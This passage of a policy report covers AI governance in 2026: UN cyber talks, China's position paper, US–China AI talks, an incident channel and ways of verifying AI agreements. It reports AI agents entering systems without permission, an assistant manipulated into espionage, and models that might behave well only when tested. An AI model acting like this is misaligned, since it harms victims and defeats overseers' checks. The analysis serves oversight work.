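If a hospital needs five years to switch, and its records must stay secret for 20 years after that, it should worry about any attack that arrives within 25 years.

The rule favours warning everyone at once. The argument for secrecy is that a full description of the weakness may be all an attacker needs. In the secret case, officials gave everyone the advice and withheld the details, so Chinese and American banks could act on the same warning. But a government that knows the details can work out which of its own systems are most exposed, and may be able to read other people's messages in the meantime. Beijing has reason to suspect Washington of doing so, and Washington would suspect Beijing if a Chinese laboratory had made the discovery.

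The UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities does not specify who should be told first. One workable approach would be to tell standards bodies and the operators of the most exposed systems privately, with a short, fixed deadline, and then warn the public. Choosing the operators would be political, because China would hardly see the arrangement as cooperation if it included Visa but not UnionPay, Visa's Chinese counterpart. Publishing results openly avoids this problem, since Chinese cryptographers can check Anthropic's four papers as well as anyone else can.

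### The UN's Global Mechanism

States now have a permanent forum for discussing such questions, the Global Mechanism, which replaced the UN working group on cyberspace that finished in July 2025. China Daily's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) dates the resolution that established the Mechanism to November 2025. Every UN member can take part, and the Mechanism decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision. After an organisational session in March 2026, it held its first full meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July. Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired it.

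*Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), shows that states repeatedly raised AI in the debate on threats. France, Japan and Brazil were among those that said AI could help find flaws faster, increase the number of attacks and let less skilled people take part. Several states wanted plans for moving to quantum-resistant encryption, and Malaysia is preparing one. UNIDIR records no decision on AI. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, the second day of the debate on threats.

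Delegates also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate other UN work on AI. The request is sensible but leaves a gap. If a company's AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital by accident, neither the AI dialogue nor the Mechanism, which deals with the conduct of states, is clearly responsible for addressing it.

The Mechanism has two working groups for more practical discussion. Australia and Egypt lead the one on new threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on basic defences. Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all the members, not the chair, should choose these leaders. By 16 November, López had arranged a pool of experts and sent out guiding questions for the groups. This was almost four months after the July meeting, enough time for an attacker's methods to change several times.

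States also disagree about which outside organisations may attend the talks. Some objected to particular organisations, and said the rules allow such objections and keep the talks from becoming politicised. Others said the objections deprive the Mechanism of expertise. Outside expertise matters more for AI than for older technology, because developers and independent testers hold most of the evidence about what AI agents did.

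### China's position paper, proposal by proposal

China submitted its own programme to the July meeting. The table below lists the proposals in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Proposal | New or restated | Could others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the UN Charter online, without force or interference | Restates what UN experts accepted in 2013 and 2015 | Only by arguing over particular acts |
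| Build trust through talks and avoid a cyber arms race | Restates China's 2017 strategy | Talks, yes; secret arsenals, no |
| Do not sabotage critical infrastructure | Restates a UN norm but names the defence industry | The damage, usually; the culprit, often not |
| Respect digital sovereignty, including the choice of AI suppliers | Presented as new | Public bans, yes; private pressure, rarely |
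| Avoid "over-securitization", monopolies and exclusive arrangements | Restates the 2023 AI initiative | Not without definitions |
| Keep supply chains open and help developing countries | Restates the 2024 UN resolution that China led | Yes, if China gave amounts and dates |
| Write rules that keep pace with AI and quantum technology | Partly new | Yes, once somebody drafts them |
| Let governments lead, with others taking part | Restates China's usual position | Yes, from records of who may attend |
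| Set global standards for testing the risks of large AI models | Carried over from China's AI proposals | Yes, from published tests |
| Agree on principles for moving data across borders | Develops the 2020 data initiative | Partly, from national laws |

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents "respecting digital sovereignty" as the next principle after cyber sovereignty. Cyber sovereignty concerned a state's authority over the networks on its territory. China now adds a right to choose AI products from any country without being "coerced into taking sides". This will appeal to governments that want Chinese models or equipment and face American pressure to refuse them. But a government that bans Chinese models is also choosing its suppliers. China would probably call the ban over-securitisation, and the position paper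 offers no way to tell a legitimate choice from an illegitimate one.

China's clause on infrastructure says that no country shall "sabotage" another's energy, transport, water, finance or public services. This is narrower than it looks, because it does not cover spying or hidden access that a government obtains now and could use for sabotage later. The clause also mentions the defence industry, which is odd because arms factories are among the first things an enemy would attack in a war. Even so, China has made a written commitment in a UN forum that other governments can quote back to it.

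The testing proposal would be the easiest to check, at least for open-weight models. The main omissions concern that week's events. China does not mention AI agents that escape human direction, a duty to warn a victim, the disclosure of software flaws, or how to determine who carried out an attack. Its diplomats presumably wrote the text before OpenAI's announcement. China's internet regulator had come closer to the subject on 17 July, when it proposed common standards and safety measures for AI agents, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*. If those standards required agents to identify themselves, they could help engineers distinguish an agent that had escaped human direction from an attacker, unless the attacker faked the identification.

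### Accusations of hacking

Western governments accuse China of the kind of conduct that its position paper condemns. In February 2024 CISA and partner agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had hidden in American energy, water, transport and communications networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries accused three Chinese companies of supporting a worldwide espionage campaign against telecommunications firms. In a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the centre had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75 percent of them were linked to states. He named Russia, China and Iran, but the figure covers all states together.

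In the best-documented accusation involving AI, Anthropic said that a China-linked group had manipulated its coding assistant in September 2025 to spy on 30 organisations, as CircleID reported. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, but the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work without direct human control. Anthropic did not name the victims. It could study the attackers' use of its model in detail, but outsiders cannot check its account because they cannot see the records.

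China denies state hacking and says it opposes all cyberattacks. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called the Volt Typhoon case an American fabrication. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three people on a wanted list, alleging that they worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and had attacked the Asian Winter Games. That October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. Such charges could be true, since documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had entered the servers of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker.

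The public evidence against China is probably stronger, because Western agencies have published more technical detail that private security firms could compare with their own findings. But allied agencies share intelligence, so the 13 signatories did not necessarily each investigate. Proof that one government hacks is not evidence of whether the other does, and both probably do.

### Why disputed attribution gets in the way

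If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American water utility during a badly configured test, the utility's engineers would see an intrusion from China into the kind of network that Volt Typhoon allegedly entered. Beijing could call to say it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack might say the same thing.

An example with invented numbers shows how little the call would achieve. If American officials think that 10 percent of such intrusions are accidents, and that a guilty government would claim an accident half the time, they expect 10 honest explanations and 45 false ones out of every 100 intrusions. After hearing the explanation, they should put the chance of an accident at only about 18 percent (10 in 55). If Beijing expects that reaction, it may not call. It would need to offer evidence that is harder to fake, such as the agent's full logs, and those might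 reveal how the company tests its models.

The accuser, too, may keep quiet to protect its intelligence sources. It will also hesitate to share details of an attack with a government it suspects of launching it, even if the same people are attacking that government's hospitals.

AI is removing some of the evidence that investigators use to identify attackers, who have often been traced through human habits such as working hours, language and favourite tools. An AI agent can work at any hour and write in any language, and two groups that download the same open-weight model may leave very similar traces. Hugging Face had a detailed record of its intruder's actions but still could not identify the model involved. However, when attackers use a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer may know more about them than any government does, which gives developers an unusual role in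 accusing states of attacks.

Misattribution could happen to any government. AISI's agents were American models running on British government systems, and they used a service that hides where traffic comes from. If the software maintainer they targeted had been Chinese, and Chinese investigators had traced the traffic back, the investigators would have had sound technical evidence of an attack from a British government computer but been wrong about the intention. Even Anthropic, which had its models' complete reasoning, changed its account of their behaviour within six weeks.

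Governments can reduce the problem by asking for help before they assign blame, as the UN experts' 2021 procedure already allows. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could work the same way, with engineers stopping the AI agent and repairing the flaw before officials address who was responsible. This would be less effective against a government that sends an agent on purpose, because the victim cannot deter an attacker it has agreed not to name.

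## The US–China talks on AI, 2024–2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their officials first met to discuss AI in 2024, under President Joe Biden, but the talks stalled when Donald Trump returned to office. They resumed in 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. Each government publishes its own account of these meetings, and the two accounts have less in common than news headlines suggest.

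### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides called them "constructive". American officials complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, including export controls on chips.

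The two delegations had different expertise. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with the agencies that regulate technology in a supporting role. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington. That would fit the later American complaint about Chinese diplomats with no technical expertise.

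Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima that November. The White House announced that the two sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

The statement covers the decision but not the systems that inform it. If an AI early-warning system wrongly reports twenty missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, the president still makes the decision but may have little information other than the false report.

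### Beijing, May 2026

After returning to office, Trump concentrated on chip controls and showed little interest in safety talks. By the time he visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was worried about a sudden jump in the ability of American models, starting with Anthropic's Mythos. Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He wanted a protocol to keep such models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

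Trump was less definite. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had not formally announced it by then. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the summit's overall outcome "a mutually useful ambiguity", because Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. Later meetings were similarly ambiguous about AI.

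### What both governments confirm

The next talks on AI took place in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi's meeting with Trump at the White House. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, were there to negotiate trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue between the two countries. The ministry presumably did not count the Geneva talks because they took place under Biden.

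The table separates what both governments have reported about AI from what only one has reported. The last column includes speeches and interviews, in which American officials gave many of the details.

| Meeting in 2026 | Both governments | China only | United States only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | The leaders discussed AI, and talks would follow | A formal announcement of a government dialogue | A protocol to keep advanced models from non-state actors |
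| New York, 20 September | Officials discussed AI | The name "first dialogue" | A proposal to report AI incidents that affect national security |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, an incident channel, and faster work on military crisis communication | An agreement to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI together | An agreement to call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | The leaders discussed AI | Xi's call to guard against safety risks together and keep AI under human control | An agreement on humans in military decisions; a shared view that minimal guardrails are good |

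The Washington outcomes are the most firmly established. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and the White House announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words. One small difference is that the Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November.

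The other difference is in terminology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced an agreement by both sides to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Beijing kept using "AI" in its own list. The discrepancy is harmless, but it is a reason for caution when only Washington reports an agreement.

China's reports need the same caution, because each side attributed its own opinion to the other's leader. Hours before the White House meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi then told him that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*President Xi Jinping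 Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). The ministry also reported that Trump called for more cooperation because "AI concerns the future of humanity". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) compares that remark with Trump's post.

According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that both leaders had agreed to work together to prevent misuse and abuse. This goes further than the joint wording on the dialogue, which commits the two sides only to "exchange views".

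### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which he called one of the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would be much broader than the nuclear statement of 2024.

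China has not reported any such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for AI to remain "under human control" but does not mention military uses. His phrase could include them, and Bessent's account is plausible given what the two countries said about nuclear weapons. But no published text sets out the commitment, and a Chinese general who ignored it could truthfully say that his government had never announced it.

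Bessent's own wording also varied, from "any" military decision to "major military actions" and then to a "major military operation". An army that lets software choose which incoming drone to shoot down would break the first version but perhaps not the others. The difference is especially large in cyberspace, where defences already block intruders automatically and where people might disagree about whether an AI agent disabling an enemy's radar was "major".

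The evidence for an agreement on guardrails is weaker still. Trump told NBC News that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails, but when asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) took both remarks from Reuters. On the same day, Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. An agreement on an undefined minimum would acknowledge the issue and help officials justify further work, but it would give developers nothing to comply with.

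### The November round and the Miami summit

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue on 10 November to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's summary of the plan listed neither subject.

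On 17 November, with two weeks of the month left, neither government had announced a date for the round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Neither China's account of the summit nor his interview afterwards mentions a separate meeting of officials, and there is no public sign that one took place before the month ended. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, but it lasted an hour and also dealt with trade, Iran and Taiwan, so it could hardly have covered how to test a model.

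Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The agenda reported so far is trade. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what follows a truce that runs until 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thinks both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm exports, which could also build trust. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The incident channel would fit well into that plan, since it still lacks most of what it needs to operate.

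### What earlier hotlines show

The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, after urgent messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. The hotline carried written text, though people later remembered it as a red telephone, and operators tested it every hour. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft had taken off to help a damaged American ship, so that Soviet leaders would not think the aircraft were joining the war.

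In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added a rule about when to use such communications. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, so an officer who learned of a missing warhead did not have to decide whether to report it.

Washington and Beijing have a poorer record of communicating in crises. They agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. But in August 2022 China cut off several military contacts in protest at US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries' leaders agreed to restore military communications in November 2023.

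The crisis line worked in 2023, but Beijing chose not to answer. Chinese strategists have long suspected that a dependable line would encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China. Refusing to talk is also an easy way to show displeasure. The AI channel will be vulnerable to the same refusal unless both governments promise to keep it open during disputes over other subjects. They are handling it separately from the planned memorandum on military crisis communication, which may help.

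### What an incident channel needs

The two governments have not yet said publicly what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

American descriptions of the channel's scope have varied. In September Bessent spoke of AI incidents related to national security. By November he was describing serious incidents involving a government's own "SI" models. The second description suits models that run on their developer's servers but fits open-weight models badly. If a criminal in a third country misuses a downloaded Chinese model, Beijing will probably know no more about it than Washington does.

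A definition of an incident also has to work before anyone knows the cause, so it should depend on what happened, not why. For example, it could cover any case in which an AI system acts without permission on computers in the other country. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026. Under this definition, the same event in China would have counted as an incident whether the model had malfunctioned or someone had misused it.

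The parties then need a threshold, because nobody wants a diplomatic notice about every stray connection. Suppose that a warning costs the sender *C*, in embarrassment and disclosed information, and that silence costs *L* if the other side mistakes an accident for an attack. If *p* is the chance of that mistake, and a warning would prevent it, the warning is worth sending when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

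If the mistake would do 50 times as much harm as an unneeded warning, officials should warn whenever they put the chance of it above 2 percent. But the sender bears all of *C*, while part of *L* falls on the other country. A government that considers only the harm to itself will therefore warn too rarely, so it makes sense to write the threshold into the agreement. A simple version would require a notice whenever an AI system enters critical infrastructure, and leave lesser cases to the two countries' ordinary cyber response teams.

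Each side needs named contacts on duty at all hours, because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington and one capital's offices are normally closed while the other's are open. The desk also needs an engineer who can understand the report and a list of people to call at ports, banks and power companies. American developers would also need the desk's number, since they will often be the first to learn of an incident.

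A deadline matters because a warning sent before the victim complains is more believable than an explanation given afterward. Suppose, as in the earlier example of disputed attribution, that 10 of every 100 intrusions are accidents. If an innocent government discovers half of its accidents in time to warn the victim first, it sends five early warnings. A guilty government has little reason to reveal an attack that the victim has not noticed. If it does so as a trick in 2 percent of the other 90 cases, it sends an average of 1.8 early warnings. About 74 percent of early warnings are then honest (5 in 6.8), compared with 18 percent of later explanations. These numbers are invented, but the gap would remain even if they changed substantially.

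The deadline can only run from when somebody discovers the incident. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the intrusions it disclosed in July, so it could not have met a deadline that ran from the intrusion itself.

The first notice should contain only what the victim needs to stop the damage: times, network addresses and traces to search for. To protect secrets, it should leave out the model's weights, its instructions and the design of the test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting cooperation with limited technical information of this kind. The recipient should also promise not to use the notice to exploit the weakness it describes, although this promise is hard to enforce.

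Some notices will be wrong, and a government that expects ridicule or a formal protest after a false alarm will wait until it is certain. By then the victim may have drawn its own conclusions. The agreement should therefore let a sender withdraw a notice without penalty. The desks also need a way to confirm that a message is genuine, because a forged warning could lead a port to shut down. Regular test messages, like those on the US–Soviet hotline, would show whether anyone was answering.

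### An invented accident at a port

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills at noon in Washington, 1 a.m. in Beijing. Someone has left an internet connection open, and the agent enters the computer that schedules the cranes at a Chinese port. At 12:40 p.m. in Washington, the company's monitoring system raises an alarm. An engineer shuts the agent down, sees that the computer it entered has a Chinese address, and calls the American duty desk at 1 p.m.

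The desk does not know whether the agent changed anything, but the agent has entered a port's systems without permission, which meets both the definition and the threshold. At 1:30 the desk sends Beijing a short written notice with the time of the entry, the addresses the agent used and the name of a file it left behind. The desk also confirms in the notice that the agent has stopped.

The Chinese duty officer acknowledges the notice within fifteen minutes, without accepting its explanation, and wakes the port's engineers. They find the file, disconnect the scheduling computer and restore the previous day's copy. Then they compare their records with the notice. If the two match, the American account becomes more credible. If the engineers find a second entry from an address the Americans did not mention, Beijing can ask about it through the channel before it accuses anyone.

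Three days later, the American desk sends a fuller report on how the connection came to be open and what the company has changed. If the port's computer turns out to be a decoy that a security firm set up to attract hackers, the desk withdraws the notice and both sides record a false alarm.

The procedure could fail if the engineer's phone call is delayed or never made. Her company may want its lawyers to study the incident first, especially if it expects a lawsuit, and the government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. So a channel between governments probably needs domestic laws that require developers to report incidents quickly, and perhaps protect them from some of the consequences of reporting.

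### Chip controls, mistrust and the case for talking

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought they would test a fragile détente. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, though Bessent says it has ordered few.

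Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. Beijing therefore has a reason to withhold cooperation on safety until Washington offers something on chips. Sheehan and other supporters of talks want to keep the two subjects apart for this reason. Bessent defends the same separation, arguing that human involvement in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". But in the same interview he said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington also uses safety as an argument for staying ahead.

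Trump's public position is another obstacle. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that month he called fears about AI a hoax. A channel between two governments is compatible with this position, because it restricts no model and gives no power to an international body. But it needs staff, money and cooperation from companies, which officials will find harder to get while the president dismisses the danger. Although he accepted the project, he could easily abandon it.

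Mistrust is mutual and partly justified. In a White House memo before the Beijing summit, Kratsios alleged that Chinese organisations were stealing the most advanced American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Some Americans suspect that China wants the talks in order to gather information, or to appear responsible while Trump rejects controls. Chinese commentators claim that Washington asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was winning, and that it would tighten its controls anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). The chip rules of November will have strengthened that belief.

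These doubts matter more for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Exchanging testing methods could teach a rival how to build a better model or hide a dangerous one, so the rival's motives are very important. But a warning that contains the right network addresses is useful even if the sender only wanted to look responsible, and the victim can check it within hours.

The case for starting talks now is that officials cannot build a relationship in the middle of a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" first. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. The history of the military lines only partly supports this argument, since years of contact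 did not persuade China's defence minister to take the call in 2023.

The companies whose models might cause the incidents also want governments to share alerts. At the UN Security Council in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with a few agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Roytburg points out that heavy testing requirements would suit large, well-funded companies like theirs, so they have a stake in the advice they give. That objection is weaker for incident reporting, which would require the same companies to admit their own accidents, sometimes to a government that considers them rivals.

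## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Governments decide what they report through an incident channel, so a government that doubts its rival's promises needs evidence that the rival cannot easily withhold. Most researchers look for that evidence in hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which together use as much power as a town. The finished model is harder to track because it is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

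### What outsiders can see

Researchers measure the size of a training run in operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny.

An illustration shows what such a run requires. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip that researchers use as a yardstick. The run then takes

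10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would need about 290 days, and with 1,000 nearly eight years. A state that wants to break a limit of this size in a hurry therefore needs a very large building.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how visible such buildings are. The table follows their account.

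| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; everything fits in a 12-metre container |

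In the only satellite test cited, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records are less useful for finding data centres, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw large, steady amounts of power.

Investigators can trace more chips through sales records. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder but would still be missing about a million chips, ten times as many as the run in the illustration needs. They cannot rule out that a state actively hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips would succeed.

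Checking compliance also gets harder every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, the developer in the illustration could train an equally capable model in 29 days on about 11,000 chips, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

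Inspectors who can see a data centre still cannot tell what its chips are doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that they would find no physical traces separating permitted from prohibited computations. Stolen weights are even harder to find, because a large model's weights fit on a portable drive. Inspectors also cannot catch a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a few rented machines by counting chips.

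### Registers, declarations and inspections

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. In Belfield's version, every advanced chip would get a unique number, and makers and sellers would report each transfer. He would start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then visit data centres at random. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, a check of 300 random entries would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

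A register would catch the diversion of new chips, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. It would miss many older chips, including the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that Scher and colleagues estimate have been smuggled into China. It would also miss chips made in China, unless China took part. Registers need no new technology, so they are among the measures most ready to use.

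Before using chips for a large training run, a developer would declare to the authority how many operations it plans and hand over the code and data for review. During the run, inspectors could compare power use and network traffic with the plan. Afterwards, they could take a saved intermediate copy of the model, repeat a stretch of the training from it, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. These checks would expose a developer that trained a larger or different model than it had declared, but not an undeclared run or a better way of prompting an old model. Governments could require declarations now, but methods for checking them without seeing a company's secrets are still being researched.

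Inspectors can count racks, seal doors, install cameras and find rooms that the owner left off the plan. They miss any site they do not know about, and they need the declarations to interpret what they see. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, already uses cameras and seals, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. If inspectors cannot determine what a data centre is doing, they can have its power cut and check that it stays off.

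*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies gaining access for international inspectors as the major political difficulty with this approach. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control during the Cold War, and that in the 1990s American drug companies, worried about trade secrets, lobbied against checks under the biological weapons treaty. American AI companies could be as reluctant as Chinese ones to admit inspectors.

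### Controls built into the chips

Engineers could avoid some of these visits by making chips report on themselves. To check a chip's location, for example, a trusted computer sends it a coded request and times the response. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Diverting a chip 8,000 kilometres from Europe to China would add about 80 milliseconds, which is much easier to measure than the few microseconds Belfield gives. The owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting its secret key and letting another machine respond.

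Other mechanisms would limit what the chips can do. Training requires much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions does, so a data centre with slow connections could run existing models but would struggle to train a large new one. Some researchers are trying to find ways to train over slow connections, and a developer that had one could get around this limit. Chips could also be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a signed permit, perhaps from two governments at once, which would make smuggled chips useless.

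Secure versions of these mechanisms do not exist yet. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that they were at least two years away. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress that year and expected it to take another two to five years before the mechanisms could withstand secret cheating by a capable state. Engineers would then need to build new chips or retrofit old ones.

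Beijing would likely object to chips that need a permit from Washington, because Xi wants chips that are "autonomously controllable". American generals would presumably object to chips that need a Chinese permit. Devices outside the chip that measure its power use and network traffic might be more acceptable, since neither country would have to trust the other's processor, but Koopmanschap and Barten say it is still unclear whether such devices can cover every case.

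### Testers and insiders

Shared evaluations would identify a model that is more dangerous than the size of its training run suggests, but they would miss a model that nobody submits and might miss one that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Laboratories could start immediately with open-weight models, as the testing network has done. For closed models, Scher and colleagues suggest that an international body should run the tests in its own or other monitored facilities and give governments only a summary. Developers would have to trust that body with their models, which are their most valuable property.

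People inside a secret project know things that satellite images and tests cannot reveal. Scher and colleagues propose protecting employees, suppliers and officials who report violations, cancelling any contract that forbids them to speak, and offering them and their families asylum. They estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so a large secret project would have to recruit from a small pool. One informant could reveal a false declaration or a data centre on a military base. A small, loyal team might still keep its project secret, and so might a larger team whose members fear for their relatives.

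Governments could pass whistleblower protections quickly, and the European Union already extends its general protections to people who report breaches of its AI law. Encouraging informants is more delicate between rival states. Scher and colleagues concede that paying informants might look like paying citizens to betray their country, and Beijing would probably see the asylum offer the same way.

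### How good detection has to be

No single method here is close to perfect, but deterrence does not need perfection. As a second illustration, let a state gain *g* if it cheats undetected and lose *L* if others catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, it can expect to gain (1 − *p*) × *g* and lose *p* × *L*. Cheating stops paying when

*p* > *g*/(*g* + *L*)

With *g* = 4 and *L* = 12, the chance of detection must exceed 4/16, or 25 percent. Two independent methods that each catch 15 percent of cheats would be enough, because together they catch about 28 percent (1 − 0.85²).

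The result is sensitive to how much a government expects to gain by cheating. A government that believes the first superintelligence will dominate the world might put *g* at 100. With the same penalty, the chance of detection would then have to exceed 89 percent. The penalty also has to be one that other governments would actually impose. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open how other governments should respond, yet *L* depends entirely on that response.

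### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues wrote the most complete proposal, with fifteen articles of treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group. MIRI expects superintelligence (AI far beyond people at every mental task) to lead to human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop its development, possibly for decades, but do not expect governments to agree soon.

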